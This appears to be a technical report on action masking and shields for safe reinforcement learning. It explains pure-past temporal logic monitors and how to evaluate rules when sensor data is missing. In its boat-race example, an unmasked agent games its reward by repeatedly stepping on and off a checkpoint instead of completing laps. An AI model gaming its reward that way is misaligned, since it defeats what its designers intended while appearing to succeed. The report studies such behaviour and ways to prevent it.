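# Enforcing history-dependent safety rules in reinforcement learning when the relevant facts are only partly observed

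## Safety rules about the past, and the facts they depend on

A history-dependent safety rule restricts what an agent may do now based on what happened earlier. Two examples are "do not serve this guest twice" and "do not open the valve unless it has stayed closed for three seconds". Researchers write these rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, and attach a component to the learning agent that blocks every action the rules forbid. This method works when the component can observe every fact the rules mention. But a camera can lose sight of a guest and a network can drop a message, and the component then has to apply the rules to an incomplete record.

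### Reinforcement learning and the current state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Its task is to find a way of choosing actions, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible over time.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2024, define it by these parts:

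- a set S of states, with an initial state s₀;
- a set Act of actions, and a function A that gives the actions available in each state;
- a transition function Tr, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and available action;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

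The agent starts without knowing Tr or R. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities under Tr depend only on the current state and action. At least one optimal policy therefore depends only on the current state, so an agent in an MDP does not need memory.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment works the same way, but the agent does not see the state. After each step it receives an observation, whose probability depends on the new state and the action that led there. Two different states can produce the same observation, so an agent that remembers earlier observations can do better than one that does not.

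Rules about the past are hard to enforce even in an ordinary MDP. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that carries drinks and snacks to the guests at a party. Its state contains the positions of the robot, the items and the people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The robot cannot tell one guest from another and has no memory of who received what, so it learns to bring an item to any guest by the shortest path. But the rule for the party is that every guest should get exactly one drink and one snack, and minors should get no alcohol.

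Suppose the robot stands in front of a guest, Ana, with a snack in its gripper. In one history, it has just fetched its first snack of the evening. In another, it has already given Ana a snack, gone back to a well-stocked table and fetched a second. The positions and the state are the same in both cases, but the rule permits serving only in the first, so the current state alone can't determine whether serving is allowed. Adding a mark to the state, "Ana has had her snack", would distinguish the two histories, but something has to update it during the evening. Temporal logic gives a systematic way to work out which marks a rule needs and how each one changes.

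### Pure-past temporal logic

The basic facts in such a rule are fluents, which are true-or-false facts about the world that can change from one time step to the next, such as "the robot is holding food". A trace τ = τ₀τ₁…τₙ is the sequence of these facts from the start until now, where τᵢ is the set of fluents that are true at step i.

Pure-past temporal logic (PPLTL) is a logic whose formulas refer only to the present and past of a finite trace. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a survey of 2020, build its formulas from fluents p with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, written here as Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"):

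φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Y φ | φ S φ

The fluent p is true at step i if p belongs to τᵢ, and ¬ and ∧ have their ordinary meaning. The temporal operators have the following conditions:

- Y φ is true at step i if i ≥ 1 and φ is true at step i − 1. At step 0 there is no yesterday, and Y φ is false whatever φ is.
- φ₁ S φ₂ is true at step i if φ₂ is true at some step k ≤ i and φ₁ is true at every step after k up to and including i.

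Two abbreviations cover most everyday rules. O φ ("once") is short for true S φ, and holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier step. H φ ("always so far", which the survey calls "historically") is short for ¬O¬φ, and holds if φ has held at every step up to and including now. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at the trace's last step.

The table below evaluates each operator on one short trace. The trace is adapted from the survey's example of a robot that must stay in clean areas after decontamination. The fluent *decon* is true at steps where the robot passes through a decontamination booth, and *clean* is true at steps where it is in a clean area. The booth it uses at step 5 is outside the clean area.

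| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *decon* | false | true | false | false | false | true |
| *clean* | true | true | true | false | true | false |
| Y *decon* | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| *clean* S *decon* | false | true | true | false | false | true |
| O *decon* | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| H *clean* | true | true | true | false | false | false |

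In the "since" row, the formula becomes false at step 3, when the robot leaves the clean area. It stays false when the robot returns at step 4, because the robot has not been through a booth in the meantime. At step 5 the formula is true again, even though the robot is outside the clean area, because the left-hand condition applies only to the steps after the decontamination.

Operators can also be nested. The survey's formula for "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand" is H(*bus* → Y(¬*bus* S *ticket*)), where the arrow means "if … then". Suppose a passenger buys a ticket at step 0 and rides the bus at steps 1 and 2. At step 1, Y(¬*bus* S *ticket*) is true because the passenger bought a ticket at step 0. At step 2 it is false because the passenger was on the bus at step 1 and bought no new ticket then. The second ride therefore breaks the rule, and H keeps the whole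 formula false from then on.

The party rule needs only "once". In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a workshop paper of 2023 that led to the AAAI paper, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues give the condition for serving food to a guest g as

*holding_food* ∧ ¬O *served_food_g*

The robot may serve g if it is holding food and has never served g food before. Both papers take the fluent *served_food_g* to be true if g has received food at some earlier time. On that reading, the fluent already contains the history, so the operator O adds nothing. This report instead treats *served_food_g* as an event, true only at the step right after the robot hands over the food, so that O is needed. The choice matters when observations are missing, because a component that misses one step can still read a persistent fact at the next step, but not an event that lasted only one step.

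### From a formula to a monitor

The definition of "since" looks back over an unlimited number of steps, which suggests that a component would have to store the entire trace. The following equivalence removes the need:

φ₁ S φ₂ ≡ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ Y(φ₁ S φ₂))

"φ₁ since φ₂" is true now if φ₂ is true now, or if φ₁ is true now and the formula was true one step ago. Similarly, "once φ", written O φ, is true if φ is true now or O φ was true one step ago. "Always so far" satisfies H φ ≡ φ ∧ ¬Y¬H φ. The two negations are needed because Y H φ is false at step 0, so using it instead would wrongly make H φ false at the start of every trace.

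Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues turn the equivalence into a procedure in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*. For each "yesterday" and each "since" in the formula, it stores one bit with the relevant value from the previous step. All bits start as false. At each step, the procedure evaluates the formula from the current fluents and the stored bits, then updates the bits for the next step.

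The running example is t ∧ (¬r S m), which says that an agent finishes task t and has not used resource r since it activated machine m. Checking it takes one bit, b, which stores the value of the "since" part from the previous step. The current value of that part is m ∨ (¬r ∧ b). Suppose the agent activates the machine at step 0, so b becomes true. At step 1 it does nothing relevant, and b stays true because r is false. At step 2 it uses the resource while m is false, so b becomes false. At step 3 it finishes the task, so t is true, but the formula is false because m and b are both false. The calculation at step 3 uses only the current fluents t and m and the stored bit.

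A procedure of this kind is a monitor, a finite-state machine that reads a trace step by step and reports a verdict on a formula. Each combination of stored bits is one state of the machine, so k bits give at most 2ᵏ states. The bus formula needs two bits, so its monitor has at most four states. For the party rule, the monitor for one guest and one kind of item has two states, "not yet" and "served". It starts in "not yet", moves to "served" when it reads *served_food_g*, and stays there. Four guests with a bit each for food and drink need eight bits, which have 256 combinations, but the monitor only has to update the eight bits.

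The 2020 survey by De Giacomo and colleagues proves that every pure-past formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. For the corresponding forward-looking logic, with operators such as "next" and "until", the bound is double exponential. The two logics can express the same properties of finite traces, but the best known translation from one to the other can make a formula triple-exponentially longer. The smaller bound therefore helps only if the rule is written in past form from the start, which is the natural form for a condition on whether an action is permissible now.

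The monitor keeps no record of the past except its stored bits, and every later verdict depends on them. If a failed observation makes a bit wrong, the error can persist for many steps. For "once", a missed event can leave the bit wrong until the event happens again.

### What the agent sees and what the rule needs

The 2018 paper takes its title from the restraining bolt, a science-fiction device that keeps a droid within a set of desired behaviours. In De Giacomo and colleagues' version, the bolt gives the agent extra reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies a temporal formula. The agent and the bolt observe the same world through separate sensors. The agent extracts a state s from the real world state w, and the bolt extracts a set of fluent values ℓ from w. s and ℓ need not share any features. At the party, s contains positions, and ℓ contains each guest's identity, age and items received.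 De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could help supply the values in ℓ.

Extra reward encourages the agent to follow the rule but does not compel it, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. In their 2024 paper, Varricchione and colleagues kept the two sets of sensors but replaced the extra reward with an action mask, which identifies the permissible actions before each choice. The mask has one pure-past formula φₐ for each action a, and allows a only when φₐ is true of the trace so far.

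"Partially observable" can mean that the agent doesn't see the full state of its environment, as in the definition of a POMDP. It can also mean that the enforcing component doesn't see the fluents in its own rule, which that definition doesn't cover.

Poor sight on the agent's side does no harm to enforcement as long as the enforcing component sees its fluents. After the trace ℓ₀ℓ₁…ℓₙ the mask offers the actions

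{a ∈ Act : φₐ is true of ℓ₀ℓ₁…ℓₙ}

and the agent's states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ appear nowhere in this expression. A robot with a broken camera that picks at random from the list will wander about and deliver little, yet it will not serve anyone twice. It loses reward and the rule stays intact. The argument does assume that the agent has no way to act except through the mask, and that the formulas correctly express what the designer wanted to forbid.

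Conversely, the agent's observations do not make up for what the mask fails to observe. Suppose the robot sees everything, but someone blocks the mask's camera at step 3, just as the robot hands Ana a snack. The monitor for Ana gets no input at that step. If it stays in "not yet", the mask will permit a second snack for Ana. If the designer has it move to "served" whenever the view is blocked, Ana can't get a second snack, but she gets none at all on an evening when the robot was serving Ben at step 3. Neither design determines whether the formula is true, because several full traces are consistent with what the camera recorded, and the formula is true of some of them and false of others.

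Recording the agent's own actions can reduce this uncertainty. Varricchione and colleagues count these actions among the fluents in a proof that compares masks with another enforcement method. A mask that registers the chosen action would have a record that the robot served somebody at step 3, but not of whom it served. The agent's actions are usually easier to record than the state of the world when it acted, so a rule that depends on identities or outcomes is more vulnerable to missing information than one that depends only on the agent's actions.

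### The proposal of 2024

Varricchione and colleagues state that their method applies where the relevant fluents are available to the mask, and in their closing paragraph they name an extension to POMDPs as one direction for future work. If the mask's fluents are fully observable in a POMDP, they write, the problem "trivially reduces to the present work", because the mask requires no assumptions about the structure of the underlying process.

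That is correct for enforcement, for the reason given above, but less complete for learning. The paper's theorem that a masked agent can still learn an optimal policy among the safe ones applies to an agent that sees the state s, which an agent in a POMDP does not. The mask would keep the POMDP agent within the rule, but the agent would still have the usual difficulty of learning from incomplete observations.

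The paper's only suggestion for fluents that are not fully observable is one sentence, "we can build on work on evaluating temporal logic formulas on incomplete traces". It cites as an example *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017), which constructs monitors that tolerate a temporary loss of events for formulas that allow it. The paper does not develop the suggestion with a definition, algorithm, theorem or experiment. A November 2024 extended abstract by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, which has the same title as the full paper, lists continuous action spaces and multi-agent settings as future work but does not mention partial observability.

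The suggestion is reasonable, since the mask evaluates formulas on traces and Joshi and colleagues study traces with missing events. They work in runtime verification, which checks the record of a running system against a formula, and they tested their technique on traces from Google's computing clusters and the video player MPlayer. But their formulas belong to linear temporal logic, which in its standard form looks forward in time, so a mask designer would first have to adapt the method to formulas about the past. Also, a verifier that lacks the information for a verdict can wait for more events, whereas a mask has to give the agent a list of actions at every step, even when the value of φₐ is unknown.

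## Masking actions when every fluent is observed

The mask of Varricchione and colleagues permits an action a only while its formula φₐ is true of the trace so far. When every fluent is observed, the mask can check this exactly and with little computation.

### The update at each step

Like any monitor for a pure-past formula, the mask stores truth values instead of the trace, one for every subformula of every φₐ. The subformulas of ¬r S m, for example, are r, ¬r, m and the whole formula. Let v be the set of subformulas that are true at the moment. One step then goes as follows:

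1. The mask reads the current fluents ℓ.
2. It computes a new truth value for each subformula, starting with the shortest. Fluents take their values from ℓ, and "not" and "and" combine values that the mask has just computed. Y ψ takes the old value of ψ. For "since", the mask uses the one-step equivalence: ψ₁ S ψ₂ becomes ψ₂ ∨ (ψ₁ ∧ its own old value).
3. The new set of true subformulas replaces v.
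4. The agent receives the actions that are available in its state s and whose formulas are true: A(s) ∩ {a : φₐ ∈ v}.
5. The agent picks one of them, the environment changes, and the cycle starts again.

At step 0 all old values count as false. The work per step grows linearly with the length of the formulas and does not depend on how many steps have passed. The mask stores more than the bits for "yesterday" and "since" so that it can read the permitted actions directly from v.

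The boat race, one of the paper's three examples, illustrates the update. A boat sails round a track on a 5 × 5 grid, past one checkpoint in each compass direction, and the designer wants it to complete clockwise laps. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint while moving clockwise earns 3. The boat can exploit this by repeatedly stepping back off a checkpoint and forward onto it again, which gains 1 point every two moves. If one ordinary cell lies between neighbouring checkpoints, a full lap gains points at the same rate, 4 in eight moves, so the reward gives the boat no reason to prefer laps.

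The mask's formula for moving west is

φ_west = ¬(*north* ∨ *west*) S (*south* ∨ *east*)

where the fluent *north* is true at the step when the boat enters the north checkpoint, and so on. The formula is true if the last checkpoint the boat entered was the south or the east one, because on a clockwise lap those are the checkpoints after which the boat has to go west. The other three formulas follow the same pattern. Moving north requires that the last checkpoint was south or west, moving east that it was west or north, and moving south that it was north or east.

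The table follows the boat from the west checkpoint to the east one.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint entered | west | none | north | none | east |
| φ_north | true | true | false | false | false |
| φ_east | true | true | true | true | false |
| φ_south | false | false | true | true | true |
| φ_west | false | false | false | false | true |

The formula φ_north is ¬(*north* ∨ *east*) S (*south* ∨ *west*). At step 0 the right-hand side is true, so the formula is true. At step 1 the boat enters no checkpoint, so the right-hand side is false. The formula stays true because the left-hand side and the formula's previous value are both true. At step 2 the boat enters the north checkpoint, which makes both sides false, so the formula becomes false. At step 3 the left-hand side is true again, but the formula stays false because its previous value is false. The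 boat is then one cell past the north checkpoint. To go back it would have to move west, but φ_west is false, so the mask rules out the trick.

### The water tank and the party

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced the second example, a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. Each second the agent chooses "open" or "close", and it should learn to keep the water hot with little energy. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Varricchione and colleagues write this as

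φ_open = *level* ≤ 93 ∧ (*close* → Y *close* ∧ YY *close*)

φ_close = *level* ≥ 4 ∧ (*open* → Y *open* ∧ YY *open*)

where the fluents *open* and *close* describe the valve's current setting. The second half of φ_open permits opening a closed valve only if it has been closed for three steps. The number 93 follows from the same three seconds. A valve that has just opened has to stay open while up to 6 litres flow in, which takes the level from 93 to 99 at worst. From 94 it could reach 100. A valve that has just closed can cost the tank 3 litres, so 4 litres is the lowest level at which closing is safe.

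As printed, these formulas can forbid every action. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 95 a second later, φ_open is false because the level is above 93, and φ_close is false because the valve has been open for only one step. The mask then permits nothing, although the rule requires the valve to stay open. The same can happen just after the valve closes near 4 litres. One repair is to permit "open" also when the valve has been open for fewer than three steps, and "close" when it has been closed for fewer than three. The boat race needs a similar repair if the boat starts on an ordinary cell, because all four formulas are false until it has entered a checkpoint.

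The third example is the cocktail party. Its mask restricts only the action "serve":

φ_serve = ⋁_g [ *at_g* ∧ ( (¬O *served_food_g* ∧ *holding_food*) ∨ (¬O *served_drink_g* ∧ *holding_drink* ∧ (¬*minor_g* ∨ ¬*holding_alcohol*)) ) ]

The large ⋁ means that the bracket must be true for at least one guest g. The robot must be in that guest's cell. It must also hold either a snack, when g has had no snack, or a drink, when g has had no drink and serving it would not give alcohol to a minor. No formula restricts movement, so the robot always has a permitted action. The party rule requires exactly one snack and one drink per guest, but the mask guarantees only at most one of each. A mask can't make the robot serve a guest, so the reward for deliveries has to do that.

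### Learning under a mask

Varricchione and colleagues prove that removing actions doesn't remove good policies along with bad ones. Their Theorem 1 states that an agent can learn an optimal policy for the masked problem by ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger MDP, whose states are pairs (s, v) of an agent state and a set of true subformulas. A policy is optimal here if no other policy that obeys the mask collects more reward.

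The proof compares two problems. In the original problem, a policy may depend on the entire history (s₀, ℓ₀) … (sₙ, ℓₙ) of agent states and fluents. In the larger MDP, called the product, it may depend only on the current pair (sₙ, vₙ). The set vₙ contains all the formulas φₐ that are true of the history, so both problems allow the same actions. They also have the same rewards, since the mask adds none.

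If the probabilities of the next agent state and fluents depend only on the present agent state, the present fluents and the action, then the product is an MDP, because vₙ contains the present fluents that matter and the mask can compute the next set from vₙ and the next fluents. An agent in an MDP needs no memory, so a policy that sees the full history cannot do better than one that sees only (s, v).

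The theorem assumes that the agent sees v as well as s. A robot that didn't know whether Ana had received her snack could not tell whether carrying another one to her table was worth the trip. It would still obey the rule, but it might make many unnecessary trips.

The theorem also takes the formulas as given. If a designer had written 80 in place of 93 in φ_open, the agent would learn the best policy under that needlessly strict limit, and the theorem would still hold.

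The number of states in the larger MDP can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas, because each subformula can be true or false. If the agent describes its state by a list of features, the list grows only linearly, by one feature per subformula. The exponential figure is also an upper bound that a real rule may not approach. The four boat-race formulas have 16 subformulas, which could form 65,536 combinations, but only nine can occur because v depends only on which checkpoint the boat entered last, if any, and whether it entered it at the current step.

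*Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, extends the method to several agents. It defines a central mask over their joint actions, splits it into individual masks that the agents can apply without communicating, and proves that these masks preserve the central mask's guarantee.

### Shields

A shield takes a rule about the behaviour of the whole system and computes from it which actions to restrict. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in the safety part of linear temporal logic (Safety LTL), which describes things that must never happen and refers to future steps. An example is "Whenever the valve goes from open to closed, it stays closed for the next two steps as well." They also need an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that must include everything the real environment could do. For the tank, it records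 how far the level can rise or fall in one second.

To build the shield, a program first translates the rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that enters an error state as soon as a trace breaks the rule. It then combines this automaton with the abstraction to form a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses any outcome the abstraction allows. Finally, it computes the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to lie in the winning region.

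This calculation takes future steps into account. If a car is driving towards a cliff, the shield forbids acceleration at the last point from which braking can still stop it before the edge, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Solving the game produces the tank's limits of 93 and 4 litres, whereas with a mask the designer supplies them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields, assuming the abstraction is correct. A shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because every state in the winning region has a move that stays inside it. It also interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause the rule to be broken whatever the agent did later. The tank's game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds,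 a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. The shielded agents obeyed their rules throughout and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

The type of shield most similar to a mask is the preemptive shield, which restricts the agent to a list of permitted actions. Other shields correct an action after the agent has chosen it. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every preemptive shield there is a mask that permits the same actions after every trace. They build the mask's formula φₐ in cases. Sometimes the abstraction's state and the current observation are enough to decide whether the shield permits a. When the answer also depends on the safety automaton's state, they add a pure-past formula that is true of exactly the histories that lead to a state where a is permitted. An older result in logic guarantees that such a formula exists for automata derived from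 LTL.

The proof gives the mask the same information as the shield. The mask's fluents include the agent's actions and the current state of the abstraction, so something has to track that state and pass it on. The theorem therefore shows that pure-past formulas can express any restriction a shield imposes, once the results of the modelling are available. It does not show that a mask can impose the same restrictions as a shield without a model, or that a particular set of formulas matches a particular shield. Varricchione and colleagues omit experimental results for the tank because, they say, mask and shield would constrain the agent identically. That cannot be right for the two formulas as printed, since they sometimes permit no action and a shield always permits at least one.

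According to Varricchione and colleagues, building a shield takes time double exponential in the length of the Safety LTL formula and linear in the size of the abstraction. A mask needs neither this construction nor an abstraction, because the designer writes a condition for each action directly. Writing the condition is easy for "do not serve a guest twice", where the rule is already a condition on one action. It is harder for the tank, where somebody had to do the arithmetic about three seconds of inflow, and harder still for a car near a cliff. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. The tank example supports their view, since the mask's designer worked by hand from the same facts about inflow and outflow that the shield's abstraction used.

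A planning method falls between the two. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded FOND*, study planners that know every action's possible effects and must reach a goal while a pure-past formula, which they also call a shield, holds at every step. They compared three ways of enforcing it on 56 test problems, with a time limit of 15 minutes each:

- Treating the formula as part of the goal, so that the planner discovers violations only at the end, solved 31 problems.
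- Blocking all further actions once the formula has become false solved 52.
- Blocking any action with a possible outcome that would make the formula false at the next step solved 47.

Blocking after a violation is no use to an agent that acts in the real world, because it has already broken the rule. Blocking beforehand avoids this, and it derives the condition for each action automatically. Suppose the formula is a S b, and an action makes a false whenever some fact c is true but otherwise changes nothing. After the action, a S b will hold if b is true now, or if a is true, c is false and a S b holds now, so the planner can check the condition before it acts. Blocking beforehand solved fewer problems than blocking after a violation, because the planner had to evaluate thousands of extra definitions, but a mask designer who knows the effects of each action could use it to obtain the formulas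 φₐ. The conditions cover only the next step, so a car could satisfy them until every action leads over the cliff. A planner avoids that only by searching further ahead.

### Bolts and masks in experiments

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards compliance but leaves every action available. The agent also observes how far each formula has progressed, so it can learn to act differently at different stages. With this approach, the designer can specify requirements that a mask can't express, such as serving every guest, but has to scale the extra rewards against the ordinary ones.

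Varricchione and colleagues compared an agent trained with a bolt to one trained with a mask in the party environment, a 5 × 5 grid. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, in 10 runs of 4,000 episodes with at most 1,000 steps each. The bolt agent broke the rule a median of 164.5 times, or about once every 24 episodes if that figure is a count per run, as a median over 10 runs suggests. The masked agent could not break the rule, by construction. It also reached a higher median reward and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner, which Varricchione and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of actions it had to try out.

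The boat race experiment compared a masked agent with a plain Q-learning agent that had no rule to follow. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Each agent ran 10 times for 200,000 steps. The score was the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counter-clockwise moves in an episode, with a maximum of 100. The masked agent learned to sail full laps, which is the optimal behaviour. The plain agent scored 0 because it learned to step back and forth over one checkpoint. A more sophisticated learning algorithm might not have helped, since two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms also failed to learn the laps in an earlier study of the same environment.

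Both environments are tiny, and the simulator supplied the fluents without error. The experiments therefore show that masks can speed up learning in small problems, but not how masks perform with real sensors.

### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

The mask's guarantee depends on two assumptions that Varricchione and colleagues state, one of which is that every fluent in the mask's formulas is observed. This assumption is needed because the update has no rule for a missing value.

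The other assumption is that the agent has at least one permitted action after every possible trace. A shield satisfies this by construction if its abstraction is correct. A mask's designer has to check it, and the gaps in the tank and boat-race formulas show how easily a check can miss a case even when every fluent is observed. The assumption is more likely to fail when observations are missing, because a mask that forbids an action whenever the action's formula cannot be shown to hold will permit fewer actions than a mask with full observations, and at some steps it may permit none.

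## Evaluating a formula when some values are unknown

A formula can still have a definite value when an observation is missing. If the monitor recorded *served_food_ana* as true at step 2 and the camera failed at step 3, O *served_food_ana* is true at step 3 regardless of what the camera missed. If the robot had not served Ana by step 2, the value at step 3 depends on whether it served her at that step.

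A completion is a full trace that agrees with everything the monitor observed. A formula's value is settled if it is the same in every completion, so a monitor can settle more formulas when it has more information about the missing part of the trace.

### Kinds of missing information

The table lists six ways in which a record of the party can be incomplete.

| What is missing | Example | What the monitor can still rely on |
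|---|---|---|
| One fluent at one step | The camera sees the snack in the gripper but not the guest's face. | All other fluents at that step |
| Everything during a gap | The camera is dark for steps 3 and 4. | The position and length of the gap |
| An event, without notice | The network loses the message about Ana's snack, and the monitor takes silence to mean that she received nothing. | Nothing that points to the loss |
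| Order or timing | A log lists a snack and a drink under the same minute. | Both events occurred |
| The identity of an event | Ana and Ben wear the same costume. | One of the two received the snack |
| A correct reading | Face recognition reports Ben when the guest is Ana. | Nothing, unless the sensor's margin of error is known |

A trace has two possible completions if the value of one fluent is missing at one step. If a trace with n fluents has a gap of two steps, it has 2²ⁿ possible completions. There are also two completions when the order of two events is unknown or when two guests look alike.

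*Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023), a survey of monitoring methods, sorts eight cases of uncertainty by whether the monitor receives any sign of the problem. When a message is dropped silently or a wrong reading goes undetected, the monitor receives no sign. Its trace looks complete, and the real trace is not among the completions it evaluates. It can then permit Ana's second snack without flagging any uncertainty. The survey concludes that such a monitor must give a wrong verdict in some situations, and none of the methods it covers addresses events that are lost without notice.

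A designer can often turn an unmarked loss into a marked one. If every message has a serial number and message 17 follows message 15, the monitor can detect that message 16 is missing. A checksum can reveal that a message is corrupt, though usually not what it originally contained. For a sensor with a known margin of error, the designer can replace a doubtful reading with "unknown". If the water tank's gauge is accurate to within 1 litre, a reading of 90 shows that *level* ≤ 93, but a reading of 93 leaves this unknown because the true level could be 94.

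The length of a gap also matters. A mask that runs once per action can count the steps it missed, but a monitor that reads a log of events may have no way to count the missing ones. Without that count, it can't identify which reading before the gap, if any, was taken two steps ago, which it needs to evaluate the tank's rule YY *close*.

The methods below all assume that the monitor has some sign of what is missing.

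### Evaluation with three truth values

The method that needs the least computation to handle a missing value adds "unknown" as a third truth value and keeps the usual step-by-step update. The logician Stephen Kleene defined such a logic, in which "not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. The table gives the values of "A and B" and "A or B", where the order of A and B does not matter.

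| A | B | A ∧ B | A ∨ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A formula's value is known whenever its known inputs determine it. For example, "false and unknown" is false because no value of the unknown part could make the conjunction true.

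The recursion for "since" can use these tables directly. The new value of φ₁ S φ₂ is φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ the old value of φ₁ S φ₂), where each part can now be true, false or unknown. The work per step still grows linearly with the length of the formula.

In the following trace, the robot passes through the decontamination booth at step 1, and the monitor misses the value of *clean* at step 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
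|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *decon* | false | true | false | false | false |
| *clean* | true | true | unknown | true | false |
| *clean* S *decon* | false | true | unknown | unknown | false |
| O *decon* | false | true | true | true | true |
| H *clean* | true | true | unknown | unknown | false |

At step 2, the value of *clean* S *decon* is false ∨ (unknown ∧ true), which is unknown. At step 3, the monitor observes both fluents, but the value is false ∨ (true ∧ unknown), which is still unknown because the value stored at step 2 was unknown. At step 4, the robot is outside the clean area and the value is false ∨ (false ∧ unknown), which is false. If the robot had passed through a booth at step 4 instead, the formula would have become true. In both cases, the current fluents determine the value regardless of the stored value.

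A "once" formula recovers less easily from a missed step. If the monitor has never observed Ana being served and misses one step, O *served_food_ana* becomes unknown. It becomes true if the robot later serves Ana in view of the camera, but it cannot become false again, because later observations don't show what happened during the missed step. The mask's condition for serving Ana contains ¬O *served_food_ana*, so a single missed step can leave that condition unknown for the rest of the evening.

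### True in every completion

A formula is certainly true if it is true in every completion of the observed trace, and certainly false if it is false in every completion. In the decontamination example, which has two completions, *clean* S *decon* is true at steps 2 and 3 if *clean* was true at step 2, and false at both steps otherwise. The correct value at both steps is therefore "unknown".

Kleene evaluation is sound, which means that any formula it evaluates to true or false certainly has that value. A fluent is marked true only if the monitor observed it to be true, so it is true in every completion. Each entry in Kleene's tables is true or false only if every way of filling in the unknown inputs gives that result. Soundness therefore extends from smaller formulas to larger ones and, through the stored values, from each step to the next.

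Kleene evaluation can give unknown even when a formula has the same value under every completion of the missing data. Consider O p ∨ H ¬p, "p held at some time, or p never held". Suppose p is false at step 0, the monitor misses step 1, and p is false again at step 2. Both sides are then unknown, so Kleene evaluation gives unknown. But the formula is true in both completions, because the left side is true if p held at step 1 and the right side is true if it didn't. Kleene's table allows for both unknowns being false, which can't happen here because they depend on the same missing value.

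The three-valued method that Wang, Ayoub and colleagues present in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty* returns true only if a formula is true in every possible trace. They acknowledge that it does not always return true for such formulas, but the survey by Taleb and colleagues describes the method as if it did.

Nobody would write "p held at some time, or p never held" as a safety rule, but useful rules can have the same problem. Suppose the robot is holding a snack in front of a guest who is either Ana or Ben, in matching costumes, and neither has had a snack. The part of the serving rule that concerns food and these two guests is

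(*at_ana* ∧ ¬O *served_food_ana* ∧ *holding_food*) ∨ (*at_ben* ∧ ¬O *served_food_ben* ∧ *holding_food*)

Since *at_ana* and *at_ben* are both unknown, each bracketed part is unknown and so is the whole formula. But one of the two fluents must be true, and serving is allowed in either case. A mask that requires the value "true" would block serving a snack to a guest who is certainly entitled to one.

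To avoid this, the monitor needs to record that the two missing values are linked. Taleb and colleagues' earlier framework, which the survey describes, replaces an uncertain event with the set of all events that could have occurred, here "Ana" and "Ben". It runs an ordinary monitor on every path through these sets and collects the verdicts. If all the verdicts are "true", the formula is certainly true. The framework also uses the share of paths that lead to each verdict as a rough guide to its likelihood, but this share is a probability only if all paths are equally likely.

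Kleene evaluation is exact when the parts of a formula depend on different missing values and those values can vary independently. This holds for *clean* S *decon*, and for the condition *holding_food* ∧ ¬O *served_food_g* for a single guest. Errors are possible when the same missing value is used twice in a formula, so equivalent ways of writing a rule can give different results. For example, (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) is equivalent to a, but if a is true and b is missing, Kleene evaluation gives unknown for the longer version and true for the shorter one.

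### The cost of certain truth

No known fast method detects every case in which a formula is certainly true. The difficulty arises even for a formula with n fluents and no temporal operators, evaluated on a one-step trace in which all n values are unknown. The completions are the 2ⁿ ways of making each fluent true or false. The formula is certainly true exactly if it is true under all of them, that is, if it is a propositional tautology.

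A monitor that recognizes every case where a formula must be true, whatever the unknown values are, could also decide whether a propositional formula is valid. Its task is therefore at least as hard as deciding validity, which is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For validity, the proof is an assignment that makes the formula false. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time.

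Deciding whether a pure-past formula is certainly true is also in coNP if the number of missing steps is known. A single completion in which the formula is false shows that it is not certainly true. That completion is as long as the trace, and the ordinary update can check it in one pass. The problem is therefore coNP-complete. This argument fails if the length of a gap is unknown, because the shortest completion that makes the formula false can have length exponential in that of the formula.

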